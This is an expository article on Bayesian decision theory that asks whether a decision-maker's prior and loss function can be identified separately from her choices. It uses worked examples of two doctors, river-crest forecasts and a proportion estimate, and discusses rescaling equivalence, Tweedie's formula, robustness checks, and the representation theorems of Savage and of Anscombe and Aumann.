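# Whether a Loss Function and a Prior Can Be Fixed Independently in Bayesian Decision-Making

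## The question and the vocabulary it needs

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the decision-maker does not know. It describes the decision-maker by a prior and a loss function. The prior gives a probability for each way the world may be, and the loss function gives a number for how bad each available action would turn out in each case. In this theory, the best action is the one with the lowest average loss, weighted by the prior probabilities. People naturally treat the prior and the loss function as separate inputs, since the first seems to describe beliefs and the second values. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have long asked whether the two are in fact separate.

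Two doctors in the same clinic see patients with the same complaint. Dr Adams thinks the disease that causes it is rare, and that missing a case would be far worse than treating a healthy person. Dr Baker thinks the disease is common and considers the two errors equally bad. They interpret symptoms and test results in the same way, and they treat exactly the same patients. Compared with Baker, Adams is less inclined to treat because she thinks the disease is rare, and more inclined to treat because she worries more about missing a case. These two differences happen to cancel out. If the clinic's manager had only the doctors' complete treatment records, what could she learn about what either doctor believes or how bad either considers each error?

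Adams and Baker treat the patients already in the records the same way, but their decisions can differ when circumstances change. If a careful survey finds that the disease is as common as Baker thought, he carries on as before, while Adams, who still dreads missed cases, begins to treat people she would earlier have sent home. Separating the doctors' beliefs about the disease from their feelings about error also matters to anyone who needs only one of the two. For example, a planner working out how many hospital beds the disease will fill could use their estimates of how common it is, but has no use for their feelings about error.

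### States, acts, losses and probabilities

Herman Rubin, a statistician at Purdue University who worked on this question for decades, thought that most users of statistics do not state their problem. In *Prior Bayes* (2011), he wrote that the typical user asks for "THE answer", as if the data alone could supply it. He asked users to specify four things first: an unknown state of nature, a probability distribution of the observations given that state, a set of possible actions, and the consequences of each action in each state.

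A state is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world may be. The doctors have two states to consider, since the patient either has the disease or does not. In many statistical problems the state is the unknown value of a parameter, such as the average effect of a drug. An act, or action, is an option open to the decision-maker. A consequence is what follows from an act in a given state. With two acts and two states, the doctors have four possible consequences to consider.

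| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | The disease meets treatment in time | A healthy person bears the side effects |
| Do not treat | A missed case | A healthy person goes home |

A loss function, written $L(s,a)$, assigns a number to how bad act $a$ is if the state is $s$. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) uses this setup, with the loss function linking a space of states, a space of decisions and a space of consequences. Utility is loss with the sign reversed, so minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Statisticians tend to use losses and economists utilities. Because the loss depends on both the state and the act, the same outcome can count more heavily in one state than in another, which causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

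The prior, $\pi(s)$, is the decision-maker's probability for each state before seeing the data. The likelihood, $\ell(y\mid s)$, is the probability of observing data $y$ if the state is $s$: how often, for instance, people with the disease run a fever, and how often people without it do. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the decision-maker's probability for each state after seeing the data. With $n$ states it reads

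$$\pi(s_i\mid y)=\frac{\ell(y\mid s_i)\,\pi(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(y\mid s_j)\,\pi(s_j)}.$$

The denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The expected loss of an act is then the sum, over the states, of the posterior probability of the state times the loss of the act in that state:

$$E[L(a)\mid y]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(s_i\mid y)\,L(s_i,a).$$

The Bayes action is the act that minimizes this sum. If there are no data yet, the prior replaces the posterior.

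Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, considers a statistician who must choose among several models, one of which is correct. The losses form a square table, with one row for each model the statistician might choose and one column for each model that might be correct. The diagonal entries are zero because choosing the correct model incurs no loss. If every mistake incurs a loss of one, the expected loss of choosing a model is one minus its posterior probability, so the Bayes action is to choose the most probable model. With other off-diagonal entries, it may be better to choose a less probable model because the loss from choosing it wrongly is small. Cressie also points out that once someone has specified the losses, the table stays fixed, while the posterior changes with the data and the modelling assumptions. This is one reason why losses and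 probabilities seem separate. Evidence about the patient changes the doctor's probabilities but not how bad she thinks it would be to miss a case.

Reporting an estimate is also an act. When someone must give a single number for an unknown quantity, the best choice is the posterior mean if their loss is the squared error, and the posterior median if it is the absolute error. Two people with the same posterior but different loss functions can therefore report different numbers, and neither has to report the value they think most likely.

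The manager in the example sees more than one decision, and with enough records she sees a decision rule, a function that assigns an act to every possible body of data. A Bayesian can evaluate a whole rule before seeing the data. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on robust Bayesian analysis, sets out the standard way to do this.

The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss over the data which that state might produce, and the Bayes risk is the average of those risks with the prior as weights:

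$$r(\pi,\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(s_i)\sum_{y}\ell(y\mid s_i)\,L(s_i,\delta(y)).$$

Here $\delta(y)$ is the act that rule $\delta$ assigns to data $y$. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* notes that a rule has the lowest possible Bayes risk exactly when it picks the act with the lowest posterior expected loss for almost all possible data. A doctor who sets a treatment policy in advance and a doctor who decides patient by patient therefore choose the same treatments, provided that they share a prior, a likelihood and a loss. We can thus speak of "the doctor's choices" without specifying which method she uses.

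### Identification and observational equivalence

Evidence identifies a quantity if only one value of that quantity is compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. The economist Manski, in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*, gives an example where identification fails. An observer sees a person and the person's mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person to move, the person might cause the image to move, or both might respond to a common stimulus. Watching for longer does not help, because all three explanations fit every movement. To choose among them, the observer has to know something about optics and about people.

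Explanations are observationally equivalent if they imply the same observations, however many one collects. Manski quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" into the literature in 1949 and used a thought experiment to distinguish this problem from having too little data. Koopmans supposed that the researcher knew the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and asked what would still be undecided. Whatever is still undecided is a problem of identification, while errors that come from a limited sample belong to statistical inference.

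If the clinic's manager has forty records, she has a statistical problem. That problem would disappear if she knew what each doctor would do with every possible patient, but she could still ask whether only one pair of prior and loss fits the rule. Adams's pair and Baker's pair both fit it, so they are observationally equivalent with respect to treatment records, though an overheard conversation might tell them apart. Assumptions matter as much as evidence. If the manager assumed that every doctor counts the two errors as equally bad, she could use the records to infer how common each doctor thinks the disease is, but her answer for Adams would be wrong.

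Identification also comes in degrees. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) objects to the habit of treating it as a yes-or-no matter, since evidence that doesn't single out one value may still confine the quantity to a range. He recommends asking what the data show with no further assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. His own early work was on choices, where the data alone show rather little. When a person picks one option, an observer learns that she likes it at least as well as the other options she had, but not how she ranks the others.

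### Stating, measuring, and whether there is a fact

The claim that a prior and a loss can be fixed independently has at least three possible meanings, and an argument that settles one can leave the others open.

One claim is that a person can state a loss function and a prior separately. This looks easy on paper, because any list of probabilities that add up to one can serve as a prior, any table of numbers can serve as a loss function, and expected loss can be computed for every combination. Statisticians have even divided the work between two people. According to Purdue University's *Remembering Professor Herman Rubin*, Rubin refused to discuss which loss function would be appropriate and insisted that one ask the client.

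This is still open to serious doubt. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, observe that most parameters exist only because someone chose to model the data in a certain way. It is hard to say how bad an error about such a parameter would be without specifying its model, so the loss is tied to the model. The doctors have less of this problem than many statisticians, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, whichever model is used.

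A stronger claim is that an observer can measure the loss function and the prior separately from choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, traces this idea to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability. De Finetti held that the terms on which a person would bet on an event reveal how probable she thinks it is, and Savage stated axioms on preferences that seemed to achieve such a measurement by yielding a unique probability. Economists call the general method revealed preference. It requires any psychological notion that can't be observed directly, such as belief, to correspond to an observable pattern in choices. The manager faces a small version of this restriction, since she may look at what the doctors do but may not ask them why.

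Another claim is that the loss function and the prior are each a fact about the decision-maker in its own right. Someone who accepts this may hold that Adams really does think the disease is rare, even if no choice of hers could ever show it. Someone else may hold that a belief is only a disposition to choose. On that view, if two pairs of loss function and prior fit every choice Adams would make in any situation, there is no further fact about which pair is hers. Fitting her treatment records would not be enough, because they cover only a small part of what she might have to decide.

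*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* allows that beliefs may be a psychological phenomenon that a probability measure quantifies, and treats as a separate question whether preferences among acts determine that measure. Baccelli likewise notes that relating beliefs to choices does not necessarily reduce beliefs to choices, so a follower of revealed preference need not deny that beliefs are real. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli cites, went further in 2001 and argued that true probability makes sense only as a primitive notion, which people disclose by telling others what they think.

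The answers can differ in an ordinary case. Adams could write her prior and her losses accurately on a card and lock it in a drawer. She would then have stated both, but the manager with her records might still be unable to work out what she wrote.

### Who has had to face the problem

Statisticians face this question when they choose a loss function. Cressie thinks that his profession has put much effort into probability distributions and far too little into loss functions, and he wants alternatives to the "ubiquitous" squared error. He works on environmental problems, where errors in opposite directions are seldom equally harmful. A flood in a town that nobody evacuated does far more harm than an unnecessary evacuation. In discussing how far a decision should depend on a doubtful model, Robert and Rousseau recalled Rubin's 1987 remark that prior, likelihood and loss enter a Bayesian decision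 only as a product. They thought statisticians had unfortunately ignored this remark, and concluded that in practice statisticians should examine the sensitivity of each component, not just that of the product.

Economists work in the opposite direction, inferring beliefs from choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes the standard practice. Economists assume that people assign probabilities to what they do not know and maximise expected utility. Many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the observed choices, so economists commonly assume that expectations take a particular form. Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities. In his 2006 lecture, he complained that economists had long forbidden themselves to use such subjective data. He thought the usual substitute, the assumption of rational expectations, was elegant but poorly supported.

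Psychologists of perception treat seeing as a decision. In a typical experiment, a person looks at a tilted bar and reports its angle. The psychologist assumes that the person has a prior over angles, a noisy sensory measurement that supplies the likelihood, and a loss for errors of different sizes. The psychologist then tries to recover all three from the reported angles. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, point out that earlier studies often fixed one component beforehand. Some measured how finely people can tell stimuli apart, some took the prior from measurements of natural surroundings, and some imposed a loss through the design of the experiment. Critics have complained that such models are so loosely constrained that several can fit the same behaviour.

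Before training a learned system, meaning a program that acquires its behaviour from examples or rewards, designers choose a loss for its errors and a set of examples in which some cases are more frequent than others. After training, they can record its behaviour at length. If they want to know what the system treats as likely and what it treats as bad, they are in much the same position as the manager with her records.

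## How a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the loss

Adams and Baker treat the same patients because each term in an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a loss. If the probability of a state rises by some factor and the losses in that state fall by the same factor, the term doesn't change.

To state this exactly, take any prior $\pi$ and loss $L$, and choose for each state $s_i$ a positive number $c_i$ and any number $b_i$. Define a new prior and a new loss by

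$$\pi'(s_i)=\frac{c_i\,\pi(s_i)}{m},\qquad m=\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,\pi(s_j),\qquad L'(s_i,a)=\frac{L(s_i,a)}{c_i}+b_i .$$

Multiplying the probabilities by $c_i$, dividing the losses by $c_i$ and renormalising is state-by-state rescaling. Dividing by $m$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. The number $b_i$ works like a bill that arrives in state $s_i$ whatever the decision-maker has done. Under the new pair, the expected loss of an act is

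$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi'(s_i)\,L'(s_i,a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(s_i)\,L(s_i,a)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,b_i\,\pi(s_i).$$

The $c_i$ cancel in the first sum on the right, leaving the old expected loss. The second sum does not contain $a$, so it is the same for every act. The new expected loss is therefore the old one divided by a positive constant, plus another constant, so it ranks the acts in the same order.

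One might hope that the way a person learns from data would reveal her prior. Bayes' rule, applied to the new prior, gives

$$\pi'(s_i\mid y)=\frac{\ell(y\mid s_i)\,c_i\,\pi(s_i)}{\sum_{j}\ell(y\mid s_j)\,c_j\,\pi(s_j)}=\frac{c_i\,\pi(s_i\mid y)}{m(y)},\qquad m(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,\pi(s_j\mid y).$$

The new posterior is the old posterior rescaled by the same numbers $c_i$, so the earlier calculation applies with the posterior in place of the prior and $m(y)$ in place of $m$. The quantity $m(y)$ depends on the data but not on the act, so the two pairs rank the acts the same way whatever data are observed.

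Cressie derives the same rule starting from the loss. He finds that multiplying a loss by a positive weight that depends on the true state has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the prior by that weight. Spanos (2012), who criticizes the decision-theoretic approach to statistics in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, does not dispute the algebra and calls the loss and the prior "perfect substitutes" in this respect. Spanos adds that a Bayesian can attach the weight to whichever makes the calculation easier.

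Decisions about gathering more data don't separate the prior from the loss either. A doctor's loss includes the cost of any blood test she orders, so rescaling divides that cost by $c_i$ along with everything else in state $s_i$. A doctor with the rescaled loss and the matching prior orders the same tests, even though her loss from a test may be greater when the patient is healthy than when the patient is ill.

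### Doctors, river forecasts and a proportion

Suppose that Adams gives the disease a prior probability of 0.1 and counts a missed case as nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, so her losses for the two errors are 9 and 1. Baker gives the disease a probability of 0.5, and his losses are 1 and 1. For both doctors, a correct decision has a loss of zero. Write $D$ for disease and $H$ for health. A doctor should treat when sending the patient home has the higher expected loss, which means when

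$$\frac{\ell(y\mid D)}{\ell(y\mid H)}>\frac{\pi(H)\times\text{loss from treating a healthy person}}{\pi(D)\times\text{loss from missing a case}}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, the frequency of the findings $y$ in ill people divided by their frequency in healthy people. The right side is $(0.9\times1)/(0.1\times9)=1$ for Adams and $(0.5\times1)/(0.5\times1)=1$ for Baker, so both treat whenever the findings are more common in ill people than in healthy people.

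A patient comes in with a fever that is three times as common among the ill.

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease, given the fever | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Expected loss of treating | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Expected loss of sending home | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |

The doctors disagree about whether the patient is probably ill, but both treat. Each of Adams's expected losses is three times Baker's, so treating has the lower expected loss for both. Setting $c=9$ for disease and $c=1$ for health turns Adams's prior and loss into Baker's. Many other pairs of prior and loss would also fit the clinic's records. A doctor with a prior of 0.01 who thinks a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm would treat the same patients, and so would one with a prior of 0.75 who thinks a missed case only a third as bad.

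Data cannot separate two people whose priors and losses differ only by rescaling. The survey mentioned earlier changed Adams's decisions but not Baker's because both took its figure as their own probability for the next patient. A third doctor, Cole, might start at 0.5 and count the errors equally, as Baker does, but have beliefs about the survey and the patient together that are a rescaled version of Adams's. If the survey finds that half the population has the disease, Adams gives her next patient a probability of 0.5, while Cole gives his a probability of 0.9 because he believes, reasonably, that people who come to the clinic are ill more often than people in general. He and Adams still treat the same patients. To tell them apart, the manager would have to know how each of them thinks the clinic's patients compare with the people in the survey.

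The same exchange is possible when the state is a quantity that can take any value, with integrals in place of sums. Diaz and Evans forecast the crest height $\theta$ of a river, in metres. Diaz has a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and her loss is $e^{k\theta}(\theta-a)^2$ with $k$ positive, so an error of a given size matters more in a higher flood. Moving the factor $e^{k\theta}$ from her loss to her prior and completing the square gives

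$$e^{k\theta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)=e^{k\mu+k^2\tau^2/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu-k\tau^2)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The result is proportional to a normal density with the same variance and a mean higher by $k\tau^2$. If Evans uses this density as his prior, with ordinary squared error as his loss, he makes the same forecasts as Diaz.

Let $\mu=4$, $\tau=1$ and $k=0.5$. Each extra metre of water then makes a given error about 1.65 times as bad for Diaz, and Evans's prior has a mean of 4.5. Without data, both forecast 4.5 metres. Then an instrument upstream indicates a crest of 6 metres, with a normal error of variance 1. Diaz's posterior has mean 5 and variance 0.5, and her concern about high floods raises her forecast by $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, to 5.25. Evans averages 4.5 and 6 and also gets 5.25. Townspeople who hear only the forecasts cannot tell whether the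 forecaster expects higher water or worries more about being wrong when the water is high.

With infinitely many states, the total $m$ may be infinite, and then the new weights are not probabilities. This happens in a familiar problem. A statistician sees $x$ successes in $n$ trials and must estimate the success rate $\theta$. She has a uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 alike, and her loss is

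$$L(\theta,a)=\frac{(\theta-a)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The denominator is small near 0 and 1, so a given error matters more to her when the true rate is extreme. Her posterior density is proportional to $\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}$. Moving the denominator from the loss into this density gives $\theta^{x-1}(1-\theta)^{n-x-1}$, which is the shape of a Beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x$. She reports its mean, $x/n$, so after 3 successes in 10 trials she reports the observed proportion, 0.3. With the same prior and ordinary squared error, she would report $(x+1)/(n+2)$, or about 0.33.

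A colleague who uses squared error can also arrive at $x/n$ by starting with weights proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. These weights, written Beta(0,0), are called an improper prior because their total is infinite. They yield a proper posterior only after at least one success and one failure. Rescaling therefore makes the two statisticians agree for each such set of data, but the colleague has no proper prior to compare with the uniform one. Someone who reports the observed proportion might have no settled opinion about the rate, or might have a uniform prior and a strong dislike of errors when the rate is near 0 or 1.

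### What rescaling cannot change

Since every $c_i$ is positive, rescaling never changes which states have probability zero. All the pairs that rescaling can produce therefore agree on which states are null, meaning that what happens in them never affects the decision-maker's preferences. However, an observer cannot conclude from choices alone that a null state has probability zero, because a state in which all acts are equally bad also never affects the choice, however probable the decision-maker thinks it is.

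Rescaling also preserves the ratios of loss differences within a state. For any acts $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ for which the denominators are not zero,

$$\frac{L'(s,a_1)-L'(s,a_2)}{L'(s,a_3)-L'(s,a_4)}=\frac{L(s,a_1)-L(s,a_2)}{L(s,a_3)-L(s,a_4)},$$

because $b$ cancels in each difference and $c$ cancels in the ratio. Suppose that the doctors can also keep a patient in for observation. If the patient has the disease, Adams's losses are 0 for treating, 3 for observing and 9 for sending the patient home. After rescaling by 9, the losses are 0, 1/3 and 1. Observation is still one third of the way from the best act to the worst. What changes is the size of these differences compared with those for a healthy patient, and it changes only together with the probabilities.

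The numbers $c_i$ may depend on the state but not on the data. A loss that can also depend on the data allows more ways to offset a change in the prior. Madruga, Esteves and Wechsler (2001), in *On the Bayesianity of Pereira-Stern tests*, examine a test of the hypothesis that a parameter has one exact value. The test accepts the hypothesis if a large share of the posterior probability lies on values no more plausible than the hypothesised one. They show that a Bayesian would use this test under a loss that penalises accepting the hypothesis when the true value is more plausible, given the data, than the hypothesised one. If the Bayesian gives the exact value a positive prior probability, the same loss leads to a different test. Changing the loss can restore the original test, but the new loss depends on both the data and the original prior density. Madruga and colleagues take this as a sign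 that the procedure does not separate probability from utility in this setting.

An observer may be unable to learn even the ratios within a state if she sees only the acts that a person chooses from a limited set. Cressie gives an example for a positive quantity $\theta$. Up to a constant factor, one of his loss functions is

$$L(\theta,a)=a-\theta-\theta\log(a/\theta).$$

If the true value is 10, an estimate of 5 has a loss of about 1.93 and an estimate of 15 a loss of about 0.95, so underestimating by 5 is about twice as bad as overestimating by 5. Yet the best estimate under this loss is the posterior mean, as it is under squared error, where the two mistakes are equally bad. This holds for every posterior, so with the same prior the two loss functions always give the same estimates, even though neither is a rescaled version of the other. An observer could tell them apart only by asking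 the forecaster to choose between two wrong estimates, instead of letting him choose any estimate.

*On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) describes another case, in which both the prior and the loss change. When a quantity is observed with added normal noise, the rule that reports the posterior mean, whatever the prior, also reports the most probable value under a second, "pseudo" prior. A Bayesian reports the most probable value if every error beyond a tiny margin is equally bad. The two priors coincide only when the original prior is normal. A record of estimates alone can therefore fit two loss functions with quite different shapes, each paired with a suitable prior.

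### Recovering one component when the other is fixed

The picture changes if the observer knows the loss function. Suppose that she knows that Evans uses squared error and that his measurement $y$ is the true value $\theta$ plus independent normal noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. She also knows his whole estimation rule, meaning the estimate $\delta(y)$ that he would give for every possible measurement. Under squared error, $\delta(y)$ is his posterior mean, and an identity known as Tweedie's formula gives

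$$\delta(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\frac{f'(y)}{f(y)}.$$

Here $f(y)$ is the density that Evans's prior and the noise together imply for the measurement, and $f'$ is its slope. The estimate is the measurement plus a correction towards values of $y$ that he expected to see more often. Torres (2026), in *Tweedie Calculus*, traces the published identity back to a 1926 work by Dyson, who attributed it to Arthur Eddington. Herbert Robbins later credited it to Maurice Tweedie. Statisticians usually estimate $f$ from many measurements and use the formula to calculate posterior means without working out the prior.

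The observer uses it in the opposite direction. She knows $\delta$, so she can calculate

$$\frac{\delta(y)-y}{\sigma^2}=\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y).$$

Integrating this gives $\log f$ up to a constant, and the constant follows because the density must integrate to one. She then has to remove the noise from $f$ to find the prior. The characteristic function of a distribution, written $\varphi$, describes it as a combination of waves of different frequencies $\omega$. For a sum of independent quantities the characteristic functions multiply, so

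$$\varphi_\theta(\omega)=\frac{\varphi_Y(\omega)}{\varphi_{\text{noise}}(\omega)}=\varphi_Y(\omega)\,e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2}.$$

The division is always possible because the characteristic function of normal noise is never zero. Only one prior has the resulting characteristic function, so the rule identifies the prior.

Two rules in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) can serve as examples. If the rule is $\delta(y)=y/(1+\sigma^2)$, the derivative of $\log f$ is $-y/(1+\sigma^2)$. The measurement then has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1+\sigma^2$, and taking away the noise leaves a prior with variance 1. If the rule is $\delta(y)=\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, integration gives an $f$ proportional to

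$$e^{-(y-1)^2/(2\sigma^2)}+e^{-(y+1)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The marginal density of the observation is an equal mixture of two normal densities centred on 1 and $-1$. The prior therefore puts probability one half on each of those two values, although every estimate that the rule produces lies strictly between them.

The method is much less reliable when the observer knows the rule only approximately. The factor $e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$ magnifies errors at high frequencies, which carry the fine detail of the prior. If $\sigma=1$, an error at frequency 5 is multiplied by about 270,000. Torres notes that statisticians face the same difficulty when recovering an unknown distribution from noisy measurements. In the worst case, under normal noise, the error may shrink only at a logarithmic rate as the sample grows. An observer with a limited record may learn roughly where a prior is centred and how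 wide it is, but not whether it has two narrow peaks close together.

The recovered prior also depends on the assumed loss. If the observer applies the method to Diaz's forecasts and wrongly assumes squared error, she will recover Evans's prior, which is normal with mean 4.5, and she won't be able to detect the mistake from the forecasts.

Knowing the prior can help in the same way. Suppose the observer has learned from another source that Diaz's prior has mean 4 and variance 1, and assumes that Diaz's loss is squared error times an unknown weight $w(\theta)$. The observer can recover the prior with mean 4.5 as before and divide its density by that of the known prior. The ratio is proportional to $e^{0.5\theta}$, which is Diaz's weight. This works because the observer has assumed the squared-error part of the loss and only has to find the weight.

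### Checking the loss as well as the prior

Since no one can state a prior or a model exactly, statisticians often test how much a decision would change under slightly different assumptions. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, propose such a test for a model that may be wrong. They find the highest expected loss that an act could have under any distribution within a certain distance of the decision-maker's posterior. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They note that the vast majority of earlier Bayesian research on robustness concerned the prior.

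Robert and Rousseau recalled Rubin's remark about the product of prior and loss in a comment on Watson and Holmes's paper. The remark comes from an article that derives the inseparability of prior and loss from axioms about rational behaviour. Robert and Rousseau objected that Watson and Holmes had only alluded to the robustness of the loss in their conclusion, and hoped to see it studied in parallel with the robustness of the model.

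Only the product of the prior and the loss matters for the decision, but a check that varies the prior and holds the loss fixed can give different results for the same treatment policy. Suppose that each doctor's prior could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction. Adams's probability then lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the likelihood ratio at which she should begin to treat lies between 0.63 and 2.11. For Baker, the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and the threshold between 0.82 and 1.22. The policy therefore looks fragile with Adams's prior and loss but fairly secure with Baker's. Varying the odds by a fixed factor, such as doubling or halving them, would remove this discrepancy, but whoever runs the check must still decide how uncertain the probability is, and that requires knowing which part of the product is probability.

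*Headline Estimation with Multiple Research Designs* (2026) considers a researcher who wants to report a single figure but doesn't know which of several research designs measures the intended quantity. Each design has a probability of being the right one and a weight for how serious an error would be if it were. These two numbers are multiplied in the expected loss, so doubling a design's weight affects the reported figure just as doubling its posterior odds would. The paper still keeps the probability and the weight explicitly separate, so the researcher can vary either while holding the other fixed.

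A class of priors can be rewritten as a class of losses. In *Asymptotic global robustness in Bayesian decision theory*, Abraham and Cadre (2004) keep one prior density $p_0$ fixed. To find the posterior mean under another prior density $p$, they multiply the squared-error loss by $p/p_0$ and find the estimate that minimizes the expected loss under the posterior from $p_0$. They therefore treat many questions about robustness to the prior as special cases of robustness to the loss.

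Losses can differ in other ways, and more data do not always reduce the effect. Changing the prior from $p_0$ to $p$ changes only how much each state counts. If the data eventually identify the true state, and none of the priors rules it out, the decisions under all of them converge. But uncertainty about the loss from each act in that state can remain. Abraham and Cadre consider a dam that costs 10 units per metre of height, while a flood costs 100 units for each metre by which the water rises above the dam. Using 100 simulated observations of peak water levels, they calculate a best height of 4.5 metres. When they allow the true loss to differ from this formula within a specified range, the best height could be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.7 metres. That interval would stay about 5 metres wide even if the engineers knew the distribution of peak water levels exactly. To narrow it, they would have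 to specify the costs of construction and flooding more precisely.

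## How Savage and Anscombe and Aumann obtain a unique probability

Although the same choices fit many pairs of prior and loss, two well-known theorems derive exactly one probability from a person's preferences. Leonard Savage proved the first in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a shorter proof of a similar result in 1963, using lotteries with known chances. Each is a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility for some probability and some utility.

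The theorems are consistent with the algebra of rescaling because both are restricted to utilities that give a prize the same value in every state. Rescaling by different numbers in different states produces a utility outside that class. Within the class, only one probability fits the person's preferences. It is her own probability if prizes are worth the same to her in every state, but the axioms do not guarantee that they are.

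### Anscombe and Aumann's four axioms

Anscombe and Aumann use lotteries with known chances, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, to measure uncertainty about events without known chances, such as a horse race. In their framework, people choose among horse lotteries. A horse lottery $f$ gives, in each state $s$, a lottery over a fixed set of prizes, with $f_s(x)$ as the chance of prize $x$. For example, a horse lottery might give a 30% chance of a bicycle and a 70% chance of a radio if Comet wins the race, and the radio for certain if Comet loses. The mixture $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h$ gives, in each state, the lottery from $f$ with chance $\alpha$ and the lottery from $h$ with chance $1-\alpha$.

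Later writers usually state the axioms as follows.

- Order: the person can compare any two horse lotteries. If she likes $f$ at least as well as $g$, and $g$ at least as well as $h$, she likes $f$ at least as well as $h$.
- Independence: she prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when she prefers $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h$ to $\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h$, for any $h$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. A fixed chance of receiving $h$ instead makes no difference to the ranking.
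- Continuity: if she prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse. No prize is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
- State-independence: if she would rather have lottery $p$ than lottery $q$ in one non-null state, with everything in the other states unchanged, she would rather have $p$ than $q$ in every other non-null state too.

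Suppose also that she isn't indifferent among all horse lotteries. Then she ranks them by

$$V(f)=\sum_{s}\pi(s)\sum_{x}f_s(x)\,u(x).$$

Only one probability $\pi$ fits her preferences. They also determine the utility $u$, up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

The probability enters only at the end of the proof. Order, independence and continuity yield a separate utility function $U_s$ for each state, so that

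$$V(f)=\sum_{s}\sum_{x}f_s(x)\,U_s(x).$$

Here $U_s(x)$ is the contribution that prize $x$ makes in state $s$, with belief and value already multiplied together. By the fourth axiom, the functions for any two non-null states rank all lotteries in the same order. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain why so weak a requirement is enough. Expected utility is linear in the chances, and two linear functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Therefore

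$$U_s(x)=k_s\,u(x)+b_s,$$

with $k_s$ positive for a non-null state and zero for a null one. The constants $b_s$ don't affect any comparison. Dividing each $k_s$ by the sum of them all gives numbers that add up to one, and Anscombe and Aumann take these numbers as the person's probabilities.

The number $k_s$ measures how much it matters to her which prize she would get in state $s$. It may be large because she thinks $s$ is likely, or because she would care more about the prizes if $s$ occurred.

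The MIT lecture notes *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describe how an observer can find this probability without going through the proof. A person who prefers prize $x$ to prize $y$ compares a bet that pays $x$ if event $A$ occurs and $y$ otherwise with a lottery that pays $x$ with chance $p$ and $y$ with chance $1-p$, whatever the state. The observer varies $p$ until the person is indifferent between the two, and records that value as her probability for $A$.

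### Savage's postulates and his definition of "more likely"

Savage wanted to derive probability without assuming any known chances. His acts assign a consequence directly to each state, and the person must have preferences among all such acts. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) summarise his seven postulates in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. P1 is the order axiom again. P2, the sure-thing principle, implies that when two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences don't affect which act she prefers. P3 and P4 connect preferences with beliefs. P5 rules out indifference among all acts, P6 is a continuity condition that requires infinitely many states, and P7 is a technical condition.

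According to P3, preferences between prizes do not vary with the event. If a decision maker prefers $x$ to $y$, she also prefers receiving $x$ rather than $y$ in any non-null event, with the rest of the act unchanged. Karni and Schmeidler give an everyday exception in which someone walking in the park may prefer to carry an umbrella if it rains but not if it is sunny.

Savage then defines "more likely" through bets. The act $x_Ey$ yields $x$ if event $E$ occurs and $y$ if it doesn't. For a person who prefers $x$ to $y$, event $E$ is more likely than event $F$ if she prefers $x_Ey$ to $x_Fy$. P4 makes this definition consistent by requiring that if she would rather bet on $E$ than on $F$ for one such pair of prizes, she would do so for every other pair in which she prefers one prize to the other.

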